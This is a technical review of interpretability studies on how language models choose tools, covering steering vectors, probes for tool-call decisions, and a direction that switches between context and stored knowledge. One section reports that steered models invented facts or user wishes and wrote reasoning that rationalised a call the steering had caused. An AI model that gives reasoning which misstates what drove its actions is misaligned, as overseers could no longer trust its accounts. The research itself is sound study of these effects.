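Four of the synthetic tools begin with "get": `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. Suppose the user asks about the weather and Wu and colleagues steer towards `get_news`. The intervention promotes "get", which the model was going to write anyway. The model computes every later token from the unaltered prompt, so it still writes `get_weather`.

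This limits switching to at most 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%. Eleven tools have a unique first word, and the model can be switched to each of them from any of the 14 others, which makes 154 pairs. A request for one of those eleven can also switch to a "get" tool, but only to the one whose name the model produces after "get", which adds at most 11 pairs. The 12 pairs within the "get" group can't switch.

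The three strongest models switch 161 to 163 pairs, close to this limit. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a name that starts with a different token, the rate rose from 56% to 89% in Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% in Qwen3-4B and from 60% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shared words also explain most of the drop in success as the tool list grows. In a looser test on the same three models, full-name success falls from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. At least 90% of the misses start with the target's first word but become a different name. First-word success stays at 90% or above, though this is weaker evidence in a long list, where many names begin the same way.

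The ToolBench list has three APIs in each of five domains, such as finance, and the three names in a domain share their first token. In the three models, steering moves the call to the right domain in 29, 30 and 25 of 30 pairs, but to the right API in only 12, 11 and 8. When Wu and colleagues replaced each tool vector with the average for its domain, every hit and miss stayed the same, and nearly all the generated text was identical. Steering between two APIs in one domain never worked. They conclude that on this list the direction represents the domain and not the API.

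This conclusion holds for the information the intervention can transmit, but the vector may contain more. If a last-layer vector can affect only the first token, and the three APIs share that token, any information in the vector about which API to pick couldn't affect the choice. Success in about a third of pairs is also what we would expect if the model picked one of the three APIs for reasons unrelated to steering. An intervention at a middle layer would be a better test, because later tokens can still attend to the altered state. Wu and colleagues don't report one for ToolBench.

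### Near-synonyms

Wu and colleagues also conclude that steering can't separate near-synonymous tools, because the tools' vectors are almost parallel. In a test of twelve pairs, with four trials per pair in each of three models, steering from `send_email` to `send_message` never worked. Steering from `play_song` to `play_track` worked only in Llama, in two of the four trials.

Both pairs share a first word. If this test also used the last layer, as the main experiments did, we would expect steering to fail because of the limit on shared names, however different the vectors were. The similarities support this explanation. In Qwen3-4B, the vectors for `send_email` and `send_message` have a cosine of 0.894, lower than the 0.941 for the search and news tools, which switch every time. Near-synonyms with different first words sometimes switch. Steering from `get_weather` to `fetch_weather` works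 in two of four trials in every model, with cosines of 0.970 to 0.997.

Cosines between tool vectors are a poor guide here because the shared prompt contributes to every state. This distorts them, as it did the raw-state cosines in the July study of headings. In Gemma 3 4B, the vectors for 200 assorted ToolBench APIs have an average cosine of 0.960, the same as the cosine between `send_email` and `send_message`. Under the same prompt, the average vectors for 200 subjects that need no tool have an average cosine of 0.957.

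There is better evidence that similarity makes steering harder but doesn't prevent it. In one task from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool selection, the model chooses among ten similar tools for each request. Steering switched the choice in 64–68% of 995 requests in the three models. It switched 47–57% among the third of pairs with the most similar vectors and 67–84% among the third with the least similar. The one complete failure that names don't easily explain was in Gemma 3 4B, where steering among ten similar sports APIs moved no call to its target.

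### Whether the vector only promotes a name

The steering direction, which is the difference between two tool vectors, might work simply by raising the score of the target tool's name. The difference between the stored output vectors for the two names' first tokens gives a direction that does this directly. Wu and colleagues corrected this difference for the final normalisation and called the result an output direction. They added it at different layers and compared it with the steering direction, using steps of equal length. They also tested the steering direction after removing its component along the output direction and restoring its length.

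The table shows how many of the 210 pairs were switched on the list where every name has its own first token. A random direction switches at most two pairs.

| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output component removed | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 23 | 170 | 101 | 203 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 |
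| Qwen3-4B, layer 21 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 28 | 183 | 147 | 175 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 160 | 130 | 197 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, promoting the tool's name accounts for all of the steering direction's effect. The output direction switches every pair, and the steering direction stops working without its output component, although the cosine between the two directions is only 0.13 to 0.25. Between halfway and two thirds of the way through the network, the steering direction switches far more pairs than the output direction and works almost as well without its output component. On the original list, removing the output directions of all fifteen tools leaves 92–100% of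 the steering direction's effect at these layers.

Wu and colleagues chose the layers where the steering direction had the largest advantage over the target's own output direction, using the same requests on which they report that advantage. They then tested those layers on the other two requests for each tool. The steering direction won every time, for example by 83 pairs to 0 in Gemma 3 4B and by 108 to 33 in Qwen3-4B.

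These results rule out the version of the name-promotion account in which the vector acts directly on the final scores. Another version remains possible, in which the model represents "the next word is *translate*" along one direction at layer 20 and a different one at the last layer, with the layers in between converting the first into the second. Removing the final-layer direction at layer 20 would then leave the representation there intact. A stricter control would use an output direction fitted separately for each layer, which Wu and colleagues note they have not trained.

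A similar pattern appears outside tool use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are mean differences computed from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. Across 12 tasks and six models, these vectors often steered the model's answer even when projecting its intermediate states onto the output vocabulary never revealed the right one.

### How well individual requests fit the vector

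Unlike the studies of whether to call a tool, Wu and colleagues also report how closely the difference between two individual requests aligns with the average difference. They took pairs of requests for different tools, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and split the result into a part along the steering direction and a remainder. The steering vector came from separate example requests.

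Patching in the whole difference had a clear effect at 29 layers across five models. At those layers, 46–86% of the difference's length lay along the steering vector (the absolute cosine between the two), compared with about 2% for unrelated directions in a space of this size. The individual differences therefore fit the vector much better than the spread-out tool states in the July study would suggest. Patching only the part along the vector achieved 30–84% of the effect of patching the whole difference, and patching only the rest achieved 17–49%, so the vector captures a large part of the choice but not all of it.

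The difference between the requests aligns with the vector just as well at a layer where it doesn't influence the call. At layer 13 of Gemma 3 4B, 65% of the difference lies along the vector, but patching in the entire difference has no effect on which tool the model picks. At layer 20, the share is 67%, and patching closes 76% of the gap between the two tools' scores. The requests evidently differ in a consistent direction well before that difference affects the choice. At layer 13, the difference probably reflects what the user is asking about, since requests for weather resemble each other whether or not a weather tool is available.

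### Whether the vector only carries the topic

Reading the tool from a model's hidden state is no evidence that the model has chosen it, because a small sentence encoder that receives only the request can do about as well. On the Berkeley leaderboard, a standard set of function-calling problems, the nearest tool vector identifies the right tool for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B and 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder, BGE-small, reaches 81% with the same method, without the tool list or any of the model's activations. On MetaTool it reaches 75%, compared with 72% for Gemma, 43% for Qwen and 77% for Llama.

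The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no instruction training, writes the correct tool's name for only 3% of requests, but the correct tool can be read from its hidden states 75% of the time. Giving it the start of the answer format doesn't help.

Wu and colleagues found that a small gap between the two highest similarities helps predict wrong calls, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because an unclear request could also produce a small gap in a sentence encoder, and each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

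The airline tools all concern the same subject, so testing on them helps separate the tool from the topic. A linear probe on states recorded during multi-turn conversations predicted with 61–89% accuracy which of five to nine tools the model was about to call. Always guessing the most common tool would have scored at most 27–57%. Steering between airline-specific tools switched 52% of 25 pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen3-4B, compared with 70% and 60% for all sampled pairs. Much of that drop probably comes from names again, since the list has three "update" tools and two each for "get" and "search". When only the first token is counted, the drops are four and eight points.

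This rules out the possibility that the vector distinguishes only broad topics, such as weather and finance. But a request to cancel a flight also differs in meaning from a request to book one, and a sentence encoder can tell those apart too. Wu and colleagues report no encoder baseline for the airline conversations.

Steering alone can't show whether a vector represents the choice of tool or the topic of the request. Suppose a vector at layer 20 carried only "the user is asking about share prices". Adding it to a weather request would still lead the later layers to select the stock-price tool, just as mentioning share prices in the request might. Successful steering shows only that the vector's content influences the choice. Keeping the request fixed and changing the tools would help distinguish the two.

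### Changing the tool list

Wu and colleagues deleted the tool that each of 15 requests needed. Three models named another listed tool in a total of 35 cases. The researchers then checked which of the remaining tool vectors was closest to the hidden state. By chance, this would be the replacement's vector one time in 14. At a middle layer, the replacement's vector was closest to the state after the deletion in 16 cases, and to the state before it, when the original tool was still available, in 8. At the last layer, the figures were 22 and 7.

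The request was identical in both runs, so topic can't explain the difference. Some difference is expected at the last layer, because the model is about to write a different tool name. The middle-layer result is more useful, and suggests that the state there already reflects which tools are available. But it rests on few cases. In 12 cases only one of the two states was right, and in 10 of those it was the state after the deletion.

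Smaller changes to the tool list hardly matter. When Wu and colleagues removed five tools or added five, vectors computed from the original list switched 18 to 20 of 20 pairs in the two 4B models and 11 of 20 in Llama, about as many as freshly computed vectors did. The vectors also stayed similar when the list was reordered, and the tool a request needed explained more than four times as much of their variance as that tool's position in the list. Wu and colleagues did not report steering across different orders. We would expect this stability if the vectors represented the tool, but they would be equally stable if they represented only the request.

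Wu and colleagues ran a more revealing test by shuffling the names among the functions, so that `translate` might set an alarm. In five of seven models, steering then produced the name that the prompt assigned to the function rather than the one a reader would expect. In those models, the link between function and name must therefore come largely from the prompt. In the other two, the learned meanings of the names may have interfered with that link.

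They also replaced the names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions. Without steering, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B still chose correctly every time. But steering switched at most 2 of 210 pairs in each of seven models, compared with 187 to 209 with readable names in the same prompts. All fifteen labels begin with the same token, so a last-layer intervention could not have worked, and the result therefore doesn't prove that the vectors depend on familiar names.

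Wu and colleagues avoid that problem in a test on the airline conversations by using probes instead of steering. They gave the tools arbitrary labels, from `act_A` to `act_N`, in two different assignments. Probes trained under one assignment were as accurate under the other, so they must be detecting something that stays constant when the labels change, such as the tool's description or the conversation itself.

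Other results point to learned associations. Tool vectors built from paraphrased requests work as well as those built from the original requests, and vectors built from English requests switch 90–100% of calls for requests in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish, with ten pairs per language. The model must have learned in training that these requests mean the same thing. The arguments of a call also depend on familiar words. After a successful switch, the model often adapts the arguments to the new tool, so a request to translate "hello" produces a call to play a song called "hello". Writing the new tool's name into the prompt has the same effect without steering. But when Wu and colleagues replaced argument names such as "song" with "p1" and "p2", the share of calls in the right format fell from 70% to 10% in Gemma 3 4B.

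Together, these experiments suggest that the model uses what it learned in training to represent what the user wants, and that later layers match this to the listed tools and retrieve a name. The timing in Gemma 3 4B is consistent with this. In a question about the weather in Tokyo, attention from the last prompt token to "Tokyo" peaks at layer 16, while attention to the tools' names rises only around layer 30. Copying layer 23's attention output at the last token from a request for another tool closes 44% of the gap between the two tools' scores. If this is right, a tool vector from a middle layer would mostly represent the user's aim, a stored concept, adjusted for the available tools, while a vector from the last layer would mostly represent a name taken from the prompt.

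The fifteen synthetic tools are as familiar as those in the July study, so they too only weakly test Chen and colleagues' argument that the weights hold no direct encoding of tools. A stronger test would use unfamiliar functions that the prompt has to explain, under arbitrary names with different first tokens. Wu and colleagues could then compute the vectors at a middle layer and apply them after reassigning the names. The vector would represent something the model had built from the description if the call went to the tool with the same function under its new name, but only the word if the call went to the tool that now had the old name.

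## Decisions that can be read before the model reasons or acts

Reading from a hidden state whether a model will call a tool raises the same problem as reading which tool it will pick, because the request alone may be enough to predict the answer. In 2026, several groups trained linear probes that predict this decision before the model writes anything, and some concluded that hidden states already encode whether the model needs a tool. But the groups trained their probes on different labels, so a good score doesn't mean the same thing in each study.

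### Need, intention and call

A model needs a tool if it would get the task wrong without one. Its hidden states may or may not represent this need. An intention to call a tool is, at its simplest, an internal state that makes a call more likely, such as the variable that Gong and colleagues changed at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. The call itself is text that the surrounding software recognises.

Models' tool calls often don't match their need for a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four models 4,000 arithmetic questions and 817 factual ones, each ten times, without tools. They counted a tool as needed if the model got at least one of the ten answers wrong. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table shows how often the models did so, calculated from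 the paper's counts.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, tool needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Models' need for a tool doesn't match their use of it on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of the factual ones. Some of these mismatches are mild, since a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool. But Llama-3.2-3B uses the calculator more often when it doesn't need it than when it does.

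A probe can detect need without capturing the other two, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is 2 when the model needs a tool and 0 when it doesn't. The second coordinate is −1 in both cases, and the later layers produce a call only when the second coordinate is positive. A probe on the first coordinate identifies need perfectly, yet the model never calls a tool. The difference between the mean hidden states for the two kinds of request is (2, 0). Adding this vector doesn't produce a call either, because it leaves the second coordinate at −1.

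### Predicting the call before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a reasoning model would eventually call a tool, using the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call mixes requests that call for a tool with requests that the model should answer directly, ask about or decline. The other benchmark combines simple tool requests from the Berkeley leaderboard with requests that none of the available tools fit. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

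Even with an AUROC of 0.95, the reasoning may still affect some decisions. If the scores for the two outcomes are normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off classifies about 88% of cases correctly. The early prediction also matches that of a probe at the end of the reasoning in a little over 80% of cases.

The probes do worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recover by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning introduces uncertainty. Another possibility is that the early reasoning tokens don't carry the information, because later tokens can retrieve it from the prompt through attention.

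Accurately predicting the outcome from a hidden state doesn't show that the model has already decided. If a model reliably reasons its way to the conclusion that none of the tools fits, any hidden state that encodes the mismatch between the request and the tools will predict that outcome, even if the model hasn't decided yet. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, which makes the outcome even easier to predict.

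Steering provides causal evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from the model's states before it reasoned. They subtracted the vector on 100 examples where the model had called a tool and added it on 100 where it had not. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength they used.

| Model | When2Call, calls stopped | When2Call, calls started | Berkeley, calls stopped | Berkeley, calls started |
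|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

A vector from an unrelated true/false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to this direction. However, the researchers steered the model while it reasoned and answered as well as while it read the prompt. The flips show that the direction influences the decision at some point, but not that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. In Qwen3-4B, steering flips more decisions with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons, which suggests that much of the effect passes through the reasoning. Steering only while the model reads the prompt would test this.

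The decisions that flipped may also have been close to begin with. In every combination of model, benchmark and steering direction, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on examples that flipped than on those that didn't. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, with steering towards a tool call, the averages were 420 tokens for examples that flipped and 158 for those that didn't.

### How the reasoning changed after a flip

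In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, it still notes that the tool doesn't match the request, but concludes that it should set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort such changes into six categories. The two judges agreed on 161 decisions flipped by steering towards a call. In 108 of these, the steered model's new reasoning included invented facts, default values or user wishes, and in 48 the model acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 decisions flipped by steering away from a call. In these, the model rarely invented anything (4 cases) and more often wavered between actions (32) or produced much longer reasoning (29).

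They conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a flip that steering has caused. This fits the added calls better than the suppressed ones, but even the added calls have another possible explanation. The vector was active throughout the reasoning, so the altered reasoning may have caused the call instead of justifying it afterwards. Many of the examples also lacked a suitable tool or a required detail, so the model could rarely reason its way to a call without inventing or ignoring something.

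### Near-perfect reading in models that rarely call

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted requests about code, mathematics, search and translation into those that require a tool and those that don't, using the same labels for every model. Linear probes at layer 18 of three Qwen2.5 models separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.9989 to 0.9996. Yet the models failed to call a tool in over 80% of the cases that required one.

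The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, is close to the made-up example above. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.9994, but the model never calls a tool, even when steered, so the probe is detecting something other than a decision to call one.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model does call tools, but not selectively. The reported rates match a test set with 96 requests of each kind, on which it called a tool for 11 requests that required one and 14 that didn't. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the hidden state once, at the last prompt token:

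h′ = h + gα(v_d + βv).

Here v is a mean-difference vector computed from all four domains and v_d is one computed from the request's domain alone, both scaled to length 1. A small classifier picks the domain, and β sets the weight of v. The gate g is +1 when a probe predicts with high confidence that the request requires a tool, −1 when it predicts with high confidence that the request doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

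On MTU-Bench, this raised the model's F1 score for opening calls from 0.18 to 0.50 and lowered its false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.05. In the counts above, correct calls rose from 11 to 34 and unnecessary ones fell from 14 to 5. With the gate removed, so that every request received the vector, the model made 35 correct calls and 48 unnecessary ones. The vector therefore makes calls more likely whether or not the request requires one, and the selectivity comes from the probe. Even with a nearly perfect probe controlling when the vector was applied, the model made no call for 62 of the 96 requests that required a tool.

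### Shared and domain-specific vectors

Wang and colleagues combine two vectors because the four domain vectors differ considerably, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.03 (search and translation) to 0.42 (code and translation). They argue that a single direction would add components irrelevant to the current domain, causing wrong tool names or malformed arguments. They tested this by changing which vectors they added while keeping the gate unchanged.

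| Vector added | Correct calls (of 96) | Unnecessary calls (of 96) | F1 | Calls with a valid tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 14 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Shared and domain | 34 | 5 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Shared only | 38 | 8 | 0.54 | 70% |
| Domain only | 12 | 21 | 0.19 | 76% |
| Mismatched domain | 41 | 11 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Random | 10 | 8 | 0.18 | 94% |

The shared vector does about as well alone as when combined with the domain vector, while the domain vector alone barely improves on no steering. Using a mismatched domain doesn't reduce the number of correct calls, but a smaller share of calls name a valid tool. These results fit a single direction for opening a call, as in the work of Chen's and Gong's groups, with domain-specific information affecting what the model writes next. However, the differences in tool names amount to only a few calls, and the combined vector may be longer than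 either of its parts, which would confound the comparison.

The low cosines are compatible with a shared direction too. If the four domain vectors have equal length, an average pairwise cosine of 0.23 means that each vector has, on average, a cosine of about 0.65 with their mean. The rest of each vector could reflect differences in subject matter, since code requests that require a tool probably differ from other code requests in other ways as well.

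### Using a need probe to start the answer

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured separately for each model which tasks need a tool, counting a task as needing one if the model fails without it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments with easy, medium and hard tasks, from adding small numbers to giving the dates of fictional treaties. By default, models call tools too readily. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

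Probes trained on 900 single-step tasks and tested on 2,250 others reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. These probes used the last prompt token's states at all layers together, so they don't identify a direction within any one layer. Probes on a single middle or final layer are more relevant to the linear representation hypothesis, and they reached 0.84 to 0.93.

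Probe&Prefill uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's answer, which states either that the model can manage without a tool or that it needs one. The model then continues from that sentence. With the cut-off at 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Prompts that discouraged tool use either prevented far fewer calls or lowered accuracy much more.

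The results behind this average differ between model families. The four Qwen3 models also make 38% fewer calls, and lose about 1.5 points of accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B, the number of calls hardly changes as the cut-off moves from 0.1 to 0.9, so which sentence the model receives has little effect. Its accuracy is about five points above the baseline at every cut-off, so the gain can't come from the probe's predictions.

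Probe&Prefill influences behaviour by giving the model information about need in words, without changing the hidden state directly. It is therefore useful evidence about what the state contains, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the probe's direction. The July study of headings had already found a 70B model in which steering along an accurate probe's direction had only a weak effect.

Sun and colleagues also compared the need probe with a measure closer to intention, the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call. Chen and colleagues had used this probability in August to rank questions. When Sun and colleagues used it to choose the opening sentence in Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 85.6% at about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% for the need probe. The hidden states evidently contain information about need that the model's tendency to call tools doesn't reflect,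 though only the probe used labelled examples.

### Which controls the three studies ran

Shuffling the labels and retraining shows whether a probe with thousands of inputs can score well on random labels. A text-only baseline shows how much a classifier can predict from the wording of the prompt, without the model's hidden states. Testing on held-out domains shows whether the probe has learned something general or only which kinds of task usually involve a tool call.

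| Study | What the probe predicts | Shuffled labels | Text-only baseline | Held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The model's later call | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Need, as labelled in the dataset | AUROC about 0.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Need, from the model's own failures | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |

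All three tested their probes on held-out examples, which guards against fitting noise. The missing text-only baseline matters more. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues built, filtering rules determine which requests require a tool, so the wording alone may distinguish those requests from the rest. In When2Tool, easy arithmetic uses numbers up to 40 and hard arithmetic uses numbers up to a trillion, so counting digits would predict fairly well whether a tool is needed.

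Sun and colleagues partly address this by training a second probe only to distinguish easy from hard tasks. At a similar number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the need probe. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out reliance on surface cues to difficulty.

The held-out test in When2Tool is also weaker than its name suggests. When2Tool trained its probes on three of the five environments in each category and tested them on all five, so most of the test tasks came from familiar environments. Transfer to six sets of ordinary search questions is better evidence that the probes generalise. On those sets, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.80, while probes trained on each set reached 0.64 to 0.84. Some of what the probe learned must therefore extend beyond the benchmark's own tasks.

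### Where the gap between need and call arises

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a tool was needed and another to detect whether the model would call one. Both labels were often readable, though need was harder to read on factual questions than on arithmetic. In late layers at the last token, just before the model chooses its first word, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. The researchers followed individual questions through both probes and traced most mismatches to the step from recognising a need to acting on it, which they called a knowing-doing gap.

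The angle between the two probes is weak evidence that the models represent needing a tool and calling it as separate variables. In the arithmetic data, the correlation between the two labels ranges only from −0.07 to 0.22 across the four models. Probes for such weakly correlated labels would tend to point in different directions whatever the model computes.

The method is also part of the reason the gap appears after recognition. The need probe is trained to match actual need, so the more accurate it is, the fewer mismatches can arise before recognition. With a perfect probe, every mismatch would fall between recognition and action, even if the probe read only the number of digits in the question. To show that the model had recognised its own limits, researchers would have to change the hidden state along the need direction and find an effect on behaviour, such as lower stated confidence,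 even where the model still made no call.

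## Following the prompt or following stored knowledge

When a tool's result disagrees with what the model learned in training, the model has to answer from one source or the other. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, November 2024), published well before the tool-use studies, reported that a single direction controls this choice in three families of models. This is good evidence for a linear switch between the two sources, but the switch doesn't encode the facts from either source.

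### The task

Each prompt contains a false statement, an instruction and a question. For example, the statement might be "Paris is in England" and the question "Where is Paris?" The right answer is "England" if the instruction is to follow only the context, and "France" if it is to ignore the context. Minder and colleagues count a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gets both answers right, so a model that always follows the context scores zero.

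Most of their tests use BaseFakepedia, in which a language model backed up each false claim with a paragraph of invented detail. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on this task, and all three reached pair accuracies of 85–95%.

### Finding the layers

Minder and colleagues looked for where the instruction takes effect by patching attention outputs at the last token between two runs that differed only in the instruction. Patching every layer would normally reproduce the other run's answer, so they searched for a small set of layers that was enough. They patched a range of layers starting at the bottom of the network and extended it upward until the other run's answer became readable at some layer. They then dropped layers from the start of the range for as long as the answer stayed readable. If later layers suppressed the answer, they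 patched those too.

In Llama, patching layers 12 to 16 switches the answer from the context's to the one in stored knowledge, or the reverse. These layers could be loading the answer itself or only recording which source to use. Minder and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the context's answer remains improbable until after layer 24.

They then kept the instruction fixed and patched between prompts with different facts. Patching only the layers after 23 was enough to change the context's answer, which again separates that answer from the choice of source. The separation is less clean for stored answers, which arrive mainly at layers 13 to 18. Changing either kind of answer required patching layer 24, so that layer may load one or the other depending on the earlier choice of source.

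### Learning the direction

Instead of computing a mean difference, Minder and colleagues trained a unit vector u at layer 16. For two prompts that differ only in the instruction, let h be the last token's hidden state in the run they alter and h′ the state in the other run. They replaced one coordinate:

h_new = h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u.

They froze the model and adjusted u until this replacement made the other run's answer as likely as possible. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and fixed the coordinate at +6 to favour the context or −6 to favour stored knowledge.

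With clamping, the fine-tuned Llama reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions. With the same vector, the instruction-trained Llama reached 73% without any fine-tuning on the task, well above its accuracy with written instructions. The base model scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The vector worked poorly in a base model that had been fine-tuned on the task. Gemma and Mistral each needed their own vector, and those vectors also transferred to versions without fine-tuning.

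The transfer matters because training on the task could have created the direction. The vector also works in models that never had that training, so they must already have had some way of using it. The instruction then triggers something the model learned earlier, just as a prompt seems to trigger Qwen3's variable for opening a tool call.

A trained vector could also change the answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The unsteered states provide some evidence against this. The two instructions produce different values along u, and the size of that difference correlates with pair accuracy at 0.908 across versions of Llama. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that disregards the instruction would show little difference along any direction that reflects it. Removing the component along u while keeping the written instruction would test more directly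 whether the model relies on that component.

### Which source to use and what it contains

If the prompt gives London as the capital of France, setting the coordinate to +6 should produce "London", and setting it to −6 should produce "Paris". If the prompt gives Rome instead, +6 should produce "Rome". The coordinate has the same value for London and Rome, so it can't distinguish them. The answer must come from the rest of the hidden state or from the context, which later attention heads can still read.

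The switch is therefore evidence of a direction for "answer from the context". It isn't evidence of a direction for "Paris is in England", because the same switch could select that claim whether the model encoded it linearly, non-linearly or only across several tokens. Similarly, in tool use, the choice of tool depends mostly on the rest of the state, not on the vector for opening a call.

Minder and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy its answer from the context. In their arithmetic problems, a prompt may state that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, or only that 5 + 1 = 8. With the second claim, the model must use the right source and also compute with the new fact.

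### Whether one dimension is enough

In Minder's task, the context always conflicts with stored knowledge. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, included cases where the two agree or where the answer needs both. They studied the same three model families and found that these cases overlap along a single direction, so they proposed one direction for the context and another for stored knowledge.

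The overlap is consistent with a switch. If both sources give the same answer, either setting produces it, so such cases need not have a distinctive value. Islam and colleagues also argue that two dimensions account for all the variance in their data. But they reject principal component analysis as a baseline because directions with high variance may not correspond to knowledge, and that objection also applies to their own variance measure.

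Their steering results don't settle the matter either. They set the two coordinates, written here as (context, stored), to (2.50, 2.00) to favour the context, (1.95, 2.50) to favour stored knowledge and (2.50, 2.50) to use both. Across four datasets and three models, the steered answers matched those given under written instructions 83–96% of the time. The midpoint of the line between the first two settings, about (2.2, 2.3), might work as well as the third, but they report neither that setting nor a one-dimensional version for comparison.

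In a further test on Llama, they tried to reduce claims that the context didn't support. Such claims appeared in 243 of 450 responses without steering, 202 after lowering the stored-knowledge coordinate and 221 after raising the context coordinate. The drop to 202 is unlikely to be chance, but a standard test on the drop to 221 gives a p-value of about 0.14 (they report 0.048), so the evidence that the context coordinate has a separate effect is weak.

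A model may need many dimensions to use the context, even if it needs only one to choose the context over stored knowledge. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions (205) in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that have the least direct effect on the output words. At layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the components along these directions among the tokens of each prompt. As a control, they shuffled the components along a different set of directions, which did equal damage to the prediction of ordinary text. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct answer. In the first two rows, the correct answer is the one in the context.

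| Test | Qwen3-8B: intact / control / shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B: intact / control / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (context) | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (context) | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.92 |
| Cities (stored) | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Sports (stored) | 0.95 / 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Celebrities (stored) | 0.96 / 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.95 |

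In Qwen3-8B, the shuffle mostly destroys the use of context and leaves stored facts intact. A separate test swapped these components between different strings of random tokens, at matching positions. This almost eliminated the model's ability to copy the repeated half of each string, which requires no stored facts. Both effects are smaller in Llama. The comparison between context use and stored facts is imperfect because the stored-fact questions have yes/no answers and no accompanying passage, so the shuffle has less to disrupt.

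Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible wrong answer that appears neither in the passage nor, presumably, in the model's memory. After the shuffle, this answer and the stored one became more likely by almost the same amount. If the shuffle had switched the model to stored knowledge, the stored answer should have gained more. These directions therefore probably help carry information from the context. A model could need many dimensions for that, even if a single coordinate has already selected the source.

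### Attention heads and earlier tokens

Before Minder's study, Zhuoran Jin and co-authors had proposed that some attention heads promote the answer given in the context and others promote the stored answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that these roles aren't fixed. In Gemma-2B, they first gave the false claim as a single sentence and picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13.

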